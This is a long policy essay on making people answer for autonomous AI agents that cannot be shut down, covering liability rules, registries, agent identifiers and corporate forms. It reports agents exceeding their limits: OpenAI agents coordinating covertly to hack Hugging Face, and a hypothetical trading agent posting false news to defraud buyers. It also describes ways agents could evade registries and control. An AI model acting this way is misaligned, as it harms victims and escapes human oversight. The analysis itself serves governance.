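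The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over AI systems under national fault rules. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states by February 2025. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October. The proposal did not include strict liability, but it might have helped cheated buyers whom the product rules leave out, because fault claims in some countries, including France, can cover purely financial loss.

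Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in October 2026, and that Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that several members see gaps in protection when large companies' experiments go wrong.

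### American cases and bills

American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Qu and colleagues mention that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim continue against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not find anyone liable. By October 2026 the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, had filed for bankruptcy, according to Kahn. In most states, product liability applies only to businesses that sell or supply the product, so it would not cover an engineer who builds an agent and runs it privately.

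The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents rely on other laws. In September 2026 a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI says the claim has no merit. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the state of California filed its own suit on 16 November. According to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

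Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Their bill would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems. At a hearing the day before, Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

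### What a deployer can expect to pay

All these proposals assume that somebody can find the defendant and that the defendant has money. Even if the law required every deployer to pay for all harm, the amount a deployer should expect to pay would be only

expected payment = p × q × min(H, W)

where p is the chance that the agent causes harm, q is the chance that anybody finds the deployer, H is the size of the harm and W is the deployer's wealth. The last term is whichever of H and W is smaller, because a court cannot collect more than a person has.

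Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and its deployer has $200,000 and a 30% chance of being found. Under strict liability, the deployer's expected payment is 0.02 × 0.3 × $200,000, or $1,200. The expected harm is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. Under negligence law, the victims would also have to prove fault. If they succeeded half the time, the expected payment would be $600. Strict liability doubles the expected payment, but the payment is still less than 1% of the expected harm.

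The effect on precautions is worse:

- Halving the chance of harm would spare the victims $100,000 on average but save the deployer only $600.
- Adding a stop key that limited the harm to $1 million would save the deployer nothing, because $1 million is still more than the deployer has.
- Hiding better, so that the chance of discovery fell from 30% to 10%, would save the deployer $800.

A deployer who cared only about money would therefore spend it on anonymity rather than safety. Judgment-proof deployers, who cannot be made to pay damages, weaken negligence law in the same way.

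Certain discovery would raise the expected payment to $4,000. If the deployer had $10 million but the chance of discovery stayed at 30%, the expected payment would be $60,000. It would reach the full $200,000 only with both changes. Compulsory insurance, or a claim on the agent's own wallet, could make more money available, but that would not be enough without a higher chance of discovery.

It leaves out prison, reputation and conscience, any of which may matter more to a deployer than $1,200. It also overstates the problem for smaller harms, such as the Leeds buyers' losses, which an engineer who owns a house could pay in full by selling it.

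### Punitive damages for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to deal with harms too large for anyone to compensate. His Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company responsible, so the threat of paying it gives the company no reason to worry about an even larger disaster.

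In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk before a disaster happens. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

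Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a system with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 billion catastrophe. A catastrophe would leave $950 million of the harm unpaid, which at a 0.1% chance averages $950,000. A court could collect that amount only after the accident, which has a 10% chance of happening, so the court would add $9.5 million to the damages for the accident. The company would then expect to pay $1.1 million in total, equal to the harm it expects to cause.

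The sum depends on the estimated chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right addition would be $950,000, a tenth as much. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his method deters only disasters that tend to follow smaller, more likely incidents.

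Punitive damages fail for another reason when a poor or hidden person runs the same system. A deployer with $200,000 and a 30% chance of discovery cannot pay for even the $1 million accident. The expected payment for that accident is 0.1 × 0.3 × $200,000, or $6,000, with or without the extra $9.5 million. Punitive damages raise the expected payment only if the first accident is small enough to leave the deployer with money. They also come too late for an agent that no one can shut down, because this deployer, unlike a company, cannot fix the system after paying for a near miss.

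Weil's proposal also has critics in AI policy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a stopgap until regulators take over. Weil argues that liability deals directly with the central problem because it makes AI companies pay for the risks they create. His argument is stronger than theirs when the company is rich and easy to identify. But the deployer of an agent that no one can shut down may be neither, so liability can play only the smaller role that his critics give it.

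### Making the model's developer pay

The law could instead hold someone richer liable. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole loss, so victims could collect from whichever has money. Qu and colleagues would keep some liability for people who "materially enable or benefit from deployment", especially when required safeguards are missing. If victims could always collect from a developer worth billions, the expected payment in the example would equal the expected harm of $200,000.

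That would be a sensible backup for closed models. The developer knows its customers, can refuse or ban them, and can raise its prices to cover claims. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies to compete with their own customers, presumably because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

Open-weight models are a harder case for strict liability. Their developers cannot see who uses a model or withdraw copies of it, and Kahn reports that strict liability could curtail open-source AI for this reason. Developers who give models away also receive little of the benefit to users. If they had to pay for all the harm, many would stop releasing models even when the benefits outweighed the risks.

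On the other hand, an open-weight developer resembles the deployer who destroys a stop key, because both release something they know they cannot take back. The developer also usually has more expertise and money. Exempting open-weight developers completely would reward companies for choosing to release agents in a way that gives up control over them.

A narrower rule would make developers liable only for dangerous abilities that they could have found by testing before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar framework, which Stanciuc reports would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. For open weights, this rule makes more sense than full strict liability, because developers can measure and reduce the risk before giving up control. But it would not cover harmful agents like the Leeds agent, which needed no special skill to post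 false news about a token.

Victims would also have to show which model the agent used. Sealed hardware may hide this, a deployer may have retrained the model, and the agent may have switched models several times. If strangers trained the model together over the internet, there may be no company to sue.

### Strict liability in the four cases

To compare the four cases with the formula, suppose each has a 2% chance of harm. Suppose also that the harm is $10 million without a stop key and $1 million with one, and that the chance of finding an unknown deployer is 30% in case C and 5% in case D.

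| Case | Expected harm | Expected payment, deployer with $200,000 | Expected payment, deployer with $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known, with a stop key | $20,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| B: known, without one | $200,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| C: unknown, uses intermediaries | $200,000 | $1,200 | $60,000 |
| D: unknown, uses none | $200,000 | $200 | $10,000 |

Strict liability works well for the rich deployer in case A, who expects to pay for all the harm and has good reason to prevent it. In case B, it gives a rich deployer a reason to keep a stop key, which would cut the expected payment by $180,000. A poor deployer expects to pay $4,000 with or without a stop key, so strict liability gives them no reason to keep one. If the worst happens in case B, the poor deployer's $200,000 covers only 2% of the harm, and the agent goes on harming new people after the money is gone.

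The rich deployer in case B could also save money by disappearing. Hiding well enough to reach case D would cut the expected payment by $190,000, slightly more than keeping a stop key would. Like fault, strict liability could therefore push some of the people it can best deter into hiding. A hidden deployer cannot openly promote the agent or collect its profits, but those losses would have to be large to change the result.

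In cases C and D, the main obstacle is identifying who released the agent. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, notes that California could sue OpenAI because everybody knew whose agents had broken in, which would not be true here. Qu and colleagues write that people who release agents for ideological or malicious reasons may not care about legal risk.

Victims might still get compensation from a public or industry fund. The European Parliament and Council allow member states to set one up for people hurt by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. A fund that collected fees from AI companies could pay the burned factory worker even if no one found the deployer. But the deployer would contribute nothing, and the agent would keep running.

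## Registering deployers and identifying agents

Fault and strict liability are of little use in cases C and D because nobody knows who released the agent. Registration is meant to solve that problem before any harm happens. The deployer gives their name to a registry, the agent carries proof of the entry, and anyone the agent harms can trace the agent to a person.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that someone suing a company does not have to track down its shareholders, because a public register already lists an address for legal papers and somebody to receive them. The United States has no such register for AI, she writes, although China registers algorithms and chatbots.

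### How registration would work

Suppose the Leeds engineer had to register the trading agent before releasing it. Designs differ, but a typical one would go like this:

1. The engineer proves their identity to the registry and gives an address for legal papers.
2. The registry records the agent's identifier, the models it runs on, what the engineer has authorised it to do, and a public key, which is a number that anyone can use to check the agent's signatures.
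3. The agent tries to open an account at an exchange. The exchange sends it a random number, and the agent signs the number with the matching private key.
4. The exchange checks the signature and asks the registry whether the entry is still valid.
5. If either check fails, the exchange refuses the agent or limits what it can do.
6. If buyers later lose money, they take the identifier to the registry or a court and obtain the engineer's name. The registry can also cancel the entry, so that every business that checks will turn the agent away.

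The signature proves only that the sender holds the registered key, not that the program is the one the engineer registered or that it behaves as its registry entry describes.

Hadfield would make the fifth step a legal duty. Employers already face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and businesses would face similar penalties for dealing with an unregistered agent. Cancelling a registration would act as what she calls an "off-switch", because it would quickly remove the agent's economic value. The program itself could still keep running as long as it had money in its wallet and somebody sold it computing power without checking its registration.

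### Identifying the person and identifying the agent

Victims need to know whom to sue and an exchange needs to know which program to refuse, but a design can provide one piece of information without the other.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the program and proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one continuing conversation with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as the instance's past incidents and links to any instances that it created or that created it. If a scammer's agent set up dozens of others to make phone calls, investigators who caught one could follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

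Chan and colleagues suggest encrypted connections to guard against an attacker altering an ID on its way to the exchange, digital signatures to guard against forging one in somebody else's name, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs to guard against attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. In their design, the company running the AI system issues the IDs. They leave open how this would work for people who run their own agents, but suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is, so a service modelled on it would not help victims find a deployer.

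The main blockchain design has the same limitation. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for registering agents on Ethereum. Each agent's identity is a digital token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. Anyone can create a token without naming a human being. Clients can rate the agent from 0 to 100, though the specification states that fake clients could inflate the ratings. The owner can also sell the token, so a swindler could buy a well-rated identity for a dishonest agent.

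Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a registry that would check who is responsible for an agent and issue the agent an identifier, usually keeping the responsible person's name hidden. The proposal came out of a workshop of 25 researchers, company staff and regulators in August 2026. The identifier would work like a car's licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. A business could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more information, such as the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive information and release it through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

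The *Autonomy Under Law Architecture* (AULA) ties agents to people more tightly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) observes that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under AULA, an independent registry would record each agent as a legal object attached to at least one identified person or company. The agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each act against those terms and the law in force at the time. If the Leeds agent's terms forbade market manipulation, the software might block the false news before the agent posted it. This works only if the agent runs inside the system, and the paper lists participants outside it among the design's limits.

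Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. Most identifiers would be traceable to a human user. Unlike AULA, his system would also have a category for agents with no human behind them. These agents could trade lawfully, but if they committed crimes, businesses would blacklist them and freeze their assets.

| Design | What it identifies | Must a person stand behind the agent? | What happens to an agent outside the system |
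|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One instance of an AI system | Usually the company running it | Businesses may limit its use of their services |
| ERC-8004 | A token that represents the agent | No | Nothing automatic |
| Hadfield and colleagues | The agent, with a name held in reserve | Yes | Each business decides |
| AULA | The agent as a legal object | Yes | Organisations should not admit it |
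| Ball | Agents and their human users | No | It may lose access to the lawful economy |

Several of these ideas are called "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out, but a system with this name may not identify the person behind the agent. Hu and Rong use the term for systems that trace an agent to a cryptocurrency wallet whose owner may be unknown. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, describes a plan to enforce "Know Your Agent" rules through internet addresses ending in ".agent". She presents it as a system for "honorable, public-facing" agents, whose deployers are already the easiest to find.

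### What the law requires so far

In April 2026, *AI Identity* reported that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would partly fill that gap, the AI AGENT Act. It would cover agents that consumers use for shopping, managing accounts and similar tasks. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that a user's authorisation would have to be documented, limited in scope and revocable, and that agents would have to keep records of their actions.

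Companies that provide these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove those that broke the rules. In return, large online platforms would have to admit their agents on fair terms. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* puts the June draft's threshold for large platforms at 50 million American users. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft would let a platform block an agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent.

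The bill therefore rewards registration with access to customers, a sensible incentive for a business. It would not cover the Leeds engineer, who built an agent for private use and provided it to nobody. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. The right to revoke authorisation also does little to stop an agent without a stop key, because a platform can close the agent's account but the agent can carry on elsewhere. In July 2026 the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee.

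Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it does not create a public register. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents carry non-transferable credentials that expire after a set time. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance what happens to an agent's credentials if the agent outlives the session in which a user authorised it.

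### Does registration depend on refusals?

Registration can do some good even if no business ever turns an agent away. A deployer who registers voluntarily is easier to contact in an emergency. But people who expect their agents to cause trouble have a reason not to register.

Chan and colleagues offer HTTPS, the secure connection standard, as a hopeful precedent. Most websites adopted it without any central authority forcing them to, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. But deployers have a stronger reason to resist than website owners did, because registering makes them easier to sue.

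In the earlier example of strict liability, a deployer with $20 million expected to pay $200,000 if she was known, but only $60,000 if she had a 30% chance of being found. Registering would cost her $140,000, and a deployer who cares only about money will register only if it brings in extra business worth more than that.

A fine for failing to register would not be enough if the authorities look for her only after the agent has done harm. Even if they then took everything she owned, her expected loss would be $120,000 (a 2% chance of harm × a 30% chance of discovery × $20 million), which is less than $200,000. The threat of prison might persuade her to register. Refusals might too, because the agent would lose business whether or not anyone ever found her.

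How well refusals work depends on the agent's profits. If businesses that refuse unregistered agents account for a share r of its revenue, and it cannot replace them, it can keep paying its bills only while

(1 − r) × revenue ≥ costs

Losing 5% of its revenue would wipe out the profit of the hypothetical agent that makes $2 a day on revenue of $40. A fraudulent agent with the same costs and revenue of $400 a day could lose 90% and still make a profit. Partial refusals therefore put honest agents with thin margins out of business long before they stop the most lucrative criminal ones.

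Businesses may also have little reason to check an agent. Hadfield and colleagues would leave verification optional and start with voluntary industry standards. An exchange that fears fraud against itself will probably check, but it has less reason to protect a stranger, such as the factory worker burned in a fire the agent started. Hadfield notes in her own paper that private schemes can manage relations only among their participants. Her case for a legal duty to check is stronger where the harm falls on outsiders.

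ERC-8226, a draft standard by a contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8004*, would let a verified person give an agent limited authority for a limited time. Contracts for regulated tokens would check that authority before carrying out a transfer and automatically refuse agents that lack it. Existing immutable contracts without this check will continue to serve everyone.

### Agents that avoid or misuse registration

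A refusal rule works only when a business knows it is dealing with an agent. An unregistered agent can pose as a human customer, and an agent that breaks into a computer system does not identify itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited security flaws, so a register would have helped identify them only if they had left their identifiers behind.

An agent can also operate under someone else's identity. A deployer might pay someone who has no money to register the agent, or steal a registered agent's private key. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but they compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, which is hard to prevent. They also warn that a stolen ID could lead investigators to accuse an innocent person who lacks the expertise to show that the system failed. *How to Count AIs* (2026)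 gives the example of an intruder that appears in a network's logs under the name of an Anthropic model, which does not show that Anthropic instructed the intruder. A court should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and not as proof of who was responsible.

Copying also makes agents harder to tell apart. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release would have the same fingerprint if it were computed from their model's weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances and link each to the people responsible for it. But an agent that copies itself can also copy its private key, and then both copies will pass the exchange's test.

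An identifier shared by many agents may be good enough for a lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If they had all shared one identifier, Hugging Face would have known whom to sue but not which agents to block, and cancelling the identifier would have stopped the innocent agents too. Ball considers a policy of deliberately blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs a particular model once agents running that model have committed enough crimes. He thinks AI systems that do AI research would then have a reason to make their successors behave well. But the policy would punish harmless agents, and a criminal agent could escape by switching models or hiding which one it used.

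Sealed hardware could stop an agent from copying its key. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft internet standard from April 2026, proposed tying an agent's identity to hardware. Each new copy would then need its own registration, and so would an agent that moved for a good reason, such as a failing machine. An agent that no one can halt depends on being able to move, and its deployer might not be around to approve the new registration.

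### Agents that outlive their deployers

A registration that is accurate when an agent is released can be useless thirty years later. Hu and Fangting write that an agent can lose the person behind it when its deployer dies or loses the keys, or when the DAO that owns it stops meeting. The agent keeps running in each case, but nobody is left to notice if its behaviour changes. They compare such agents to feral animals, which keep their abilities after people stop looking after them.

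Their paper explores a remedy through a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the registry receives proof that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common body.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the owner's agents. Someone who controlled a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the income. An heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. An agent could even hire people to pass the identity checks for an invented human, name that person as its heir, and so inherit itself. Each stronger check makes a fake identity more valuable, so there is no natural point at which attempts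 to defeat the checks would stop.

These thought experiments do not show how often such things would happen, but every registry that requires an owner faces the problem of invented humans. Hu and Fangting also acknowledge that nobody can compel agents on an open blockchain to adopt the standard, and they leave open whether an heir may decline. Many heirs would want to decline. An heir to the Leeds agent, for example, would become answerable for a program they could not stop.

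Credentials that expire are simpler. If the engineer had to renew the agent's registration every year, no one would need to prove that the engineer had died, and businesses that checked would refuse the agent once the renewal was overdue. This would limit how long the agent could do business under a dead person's name, but the program could still keep running without an owner.

### Should the law ban agents that nobody owns?

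Requiring every agent to have an owner effectively bans ownerless agents from lawful business. Ball thinks a total ban would be a mistake. Some ownerless agents may do useful work, and if the law shuts them out of the legitimate economy, crime will be the main way left for them to pay for computing. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which in his view made many of the harms of the drug trade worse. Hadfield and colleagues similarly warn that strict limits on payments could drive agents to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight.

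The argument is strongest for agents that already exist and can earn money either lawfully or through crime. But some agents that lose their lawful income will run out of money because they can't earn enough from crime. A ban may also discourage people from releasing such agents. Ball regards their arrival as inevitable, but even if he is right, a ban could affect how many there are.

Ball's category for ownerless agents also creates a loophole. If the Leeds engineer could register the agent as having nobody behind it, the engineer would gain access to the lawful economy without accepting any responsibility. The law could close the loophole by punishing people who release agents without registering themselves, while still letting an agent whose owner has died or disappeared register and earn money lawfully. Ball's argument against a ban does not rule this out, and he suggests that deliberately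 releasing such agents may one day be a crime.

Blacklisting is also weak if new identifiers are free, because a blacklisted agent can discard its old one and start again. Techdirt's *How To Bell The AI Cat?* points out that punishment presupposes a long-lived entity that will receive the consequences. For blacklisting to work on an ownerless agent, the agent would therefore need something to lose, such as a reputation built over years or money it had deposited.

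### Privacy

Many people have good reasons to hide their connection to an agent, which they might use to research an illness or criticise a government. Chan and colleagues warn that services could track an agent's identifier much as advertisers track people with cookies, and that hackers or an overreaching government could obtain the database linking agents to users. A system that keeps out agents posing as humans also puts pressure on humans to prove they are human. Ball accepts that human users would need identifiers too.

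One answer is to require identification only when the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with large financial transactions and services for contacting people. Ball would protect anonymous social media accounts, and thinks a system could confirm that an account holder is human without revealing who they are. He would not let anonymous customers rent large amounts of computing power. These narrower requirements would still cover the Leeds agent's trading and perhaps its hosting, but not necessarily the account it used to post false news.

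Hadfield and colleagues would also give an agent "pairwise" identifiers, which normally means a different identifier for each business it deals with. An exchange and a hosting company could not then compare records to profile the agent's user. They also could not easily warn each other about a dangerous agent, so they would depend on the registry to cancel all its identifiers at once. The registry would still hold the real names or know who holds them. People who do not trust their government to follow the legal process for obtaining those names have good reason to object, and no identifier can remove that risk while still letting a court find the deployer.

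### Registration in the four cases

In case A, registration mainly saves time. OpenAI took nearly a week to recognise the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own. If the agents had carried identifiers, Hugging Face could have called an emergency contact on the first day, and OpenAI could have stopped them.

The Leeds buyers in case B already know who released the agent. Registration would still help them, because the registry could cancel the agent's entry even though the engineer cannot stop the program. Exchanges that checked the registry would then refuse the agent's trades, and fewer people would buy its tokens. A registry could also refuse to register an agent that had no stop key, but that would help only before the release.

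Registration can make the most difference in case C, where the agent relies on identifiable businesses. If those businesses must check that deployers are registered, an anonymous deployer has to register, use someone else's identity or do without their services. Honest registration moves the agent into case A or B. If the deployer uses someone else's identity, investigators at least have a person to question. If only some businesses check, the agent can move to the others.

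An agent in case D deals with no business that could ask for its registration, and the smart contracts it trades through do not require registration. Strict checks elsewhere might push more agents into this case. They would also leave those agents with fewer ways to earn and spend money, because the agents could not sell their coins through an exchange or rent computing from an identifiable company.

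## Making the agent's own assets answer for harm

A register won't help victims recover money if the deployer never registered or has no money. The agent usually has some, because it has to pay for its computing. The Leeds agent started with £20,000 and earned more by selling tokens to the people it deceived. If a court could reach that money, or money the deployer had set aside before the release, the buyers could recover something even if nobody found the deployer.

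### Suing the thing itself

Maritime law has long let claimants sue a ship itself, which helps when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies and suing the owner may be futile. In such an action *in rem* (Latin for "against a thing"), officials arrest the ship, and if nobody appears in court to defend it and pay the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues compare an ownerless agent to such a ship and suggest that a court could likewise seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

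A court hearing such an action does not have to treat the thing as a wrongdoer. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the US Supreme Court decided who was entitled to the wine. A court could similarly decide who is entitled to an agent's coins without deciding whether the agent is a legal person.

The Leeds agent's coins are harder to arrest than a ship. A ship has to enter a port to be useful, and officials there can stop it from leaving. They can't seize the coins because only the agent has the private key. A court could declare that the coins belong to the buyers, but this would have no practical effect until the coins reached a business that obeys court orders and can freeze them, such as an exchange or a stablecoin issuer.

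This is frustrating for the buyers, because emptying the wallet, unlike taking the engineer's house, would also stop the agent, at least until a supporter sent it more money. The other ways of using assets put money within a court's reach before any harm happens, through a company, a deposit or an insurance policy.

### A company with nobody in it

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give software a legal identity under existing law. As LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, a 2018 article, summarises it, anyone can do this by putting a program in control of a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners, called members, do not have to pay its debts. It takes four steps:

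1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement, its internal rulebook, commits it to do whatever the program decides.
3. The person puts money into the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members and a program in charge.

Lawyers disagree about the last step. Many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and it is uncertain whether an operating agreement can override that rule.

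If the method works, the company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The Leeds buyers could name it as the defendant, deliver papers to its registered address and win a judgment against it. But no human inside the company could carry out the judgment. If the company's only asset was a wallet that the agent controlled, the buyers still couldn't collect the coins. The court could dissolve the company, ending its right to own the coins, but the agent could still spend them.

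LoPucki thinks companies of this kind would be dangerous because an algorithm could use one to gather wealth without customers being able to tell that they were dealing with a program. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over businesses that humans control because they have nobody to imprison.

Companies controlled by algorithms would also be hard to abolish. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) quotes LoPucki's warning that an algorithm could move from one type or nationality of company to another, so taking away its rights would mean amending thousands of laws. Regulators might not know which companies to look at, because most registers do not show who really controls a private company. That objection is strongest against current company law, since the law could create a new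 kind of company whose owners must identify themselves.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose such a company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp, in *How to Count AIs*. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. The owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once the new owner appeared in a public record.

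The government would issue each A-corp a cryptographic key, and whichever AI system held the key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. It could also give other AI systems narrower permissions. One might be allowed to inspect a network's settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the permission before making a payment, and the signatures would be traceable to the A-corp and its owner.

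This would simplify a lawsuit. Employers sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not use that defence, because anything an AI system did with the company's credentials would count as the company's own act. The buyers would not need to identify which of the seventeen copies posted the false news. If they sued for fraud, they might still have to prove a state of mind, and attributing the post to the company would not establish what the company knew.

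Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence the AI systems themselves, because an agent needs computing power for almost any goal and so has a reason to protect the money that pays for it. But Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can meaningfully fine an agent. Whether a fine deters an agent depends on the agent's goal and on whether the fine falls on the right program. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the second point with twins who are both content as long as either succeeds. Punishing one achieves nothing, and she will happily give her property to her sister before a court can take it. Two copies of a trading agent with the same goal and separate A-corps could shift assets between them in the same way.

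They think competition will help, because A-corps whose agents work at cross-purposes will run out of money. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a shorter version of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says the survivors will have "stable, aligned goals". But this means only that the agents' goals fit with each other, so a well-run fraud would survive too.

Hu and Rong object that the A-corp gives victims somebody to sue "without restoring causal control over the running system". Revoking the company's key would have the same limits as cancelling a registration, because an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet could keep paying for computing.

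### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may be the first country to try something similar. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" that AI agents could run entirely. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, such a company would carry the word "Automatizada" in its name and answer with its own assets for harm its agents caused. President Javier Milei defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

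Arbel and colleagues support the rule about assets but think victims may be unable to use it. The bill does not provide for agent keys or require owners to identify themselves, so a victim may never learn which company the agent belonged to.

In Argentina, Senator Daniel Bensusán warned that nobody would answer for the damage automated companies caused, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the government gave way on 19 August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised that each automated company would need a responsible person, either a human or another legal entity. At the end of August, the government was still negotiating changes to win votes, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich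 busca destrabar* (2026).

The promise would not help much if the responsible entity could be another company with no money. A human supervisor also could not stop an agent that has no stop key. The supervisor would be in the same position as the Leeds engineer, except that someone else might have decided to give up control.

### Limited personality and the people who profit

An A-corp needs a human owner, so it does not suit an agent whose owner has died or was never known. Leibo and colleagues would let the law make such an agent a legal person directly. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately. A ship, for example, can be sued without having any right to protection, while New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 mainly so that people would owe it care. An agent could therefore have duties, which a court can enforce against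 its assets, without being conscious or having a vote.

Qu and colleagues give a similar practical reason. Compensation, audits and injunctions all need a stable target that can hold assets and bear duties. The law could therefore allow lawsuits and fines against an agent, and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it human rights. An injunction would still work only if the agent obeyed it.

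The main objection is that people would use the agent as a shield against liability. Suppose an A-corp pays its owner $1 million in profits over two years and keeps $50,000. Its agent then causes $10 million of harm. The victims share $50,000, or half a cent for each dollar they lost, and the owner keeps the $1 million.

Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless start with limited liability, under which owners can lose what they put into the company but not their other property. They argue that this limit would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent would deter nothing. The second argument overlooks Shavell's point that liability can also discourage people from taking up a risky activity, such as releasing an agent.

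They also point out that the law already has ways around limited liability. Owners are liable for their own wrongs, creditors can recover payments that a company made to cheat them, and a court can sometimes "pierce the veil" and make owners pay the company's debts. But courts do so reluctantly. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. Carlton had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the court refused to make him pay merely because the companies had so little. Similarly, someone with a thousand agents could put each in its own A-corp.

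Qu and colleagues answer the objection by making the agent's assets an additional source of payment while keeping the people behind it liable. Arbel and colleagues accept that experience may justify moving in this direction, if necessary as far as unlimited liability. A middle course would make investors return any profits they had received, but no more. An investor who had received $5,000 would then risk that amount rather than a share of a $10 million claim, while the owner in the example would lose the $1 million.

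### American bans on AI personhood

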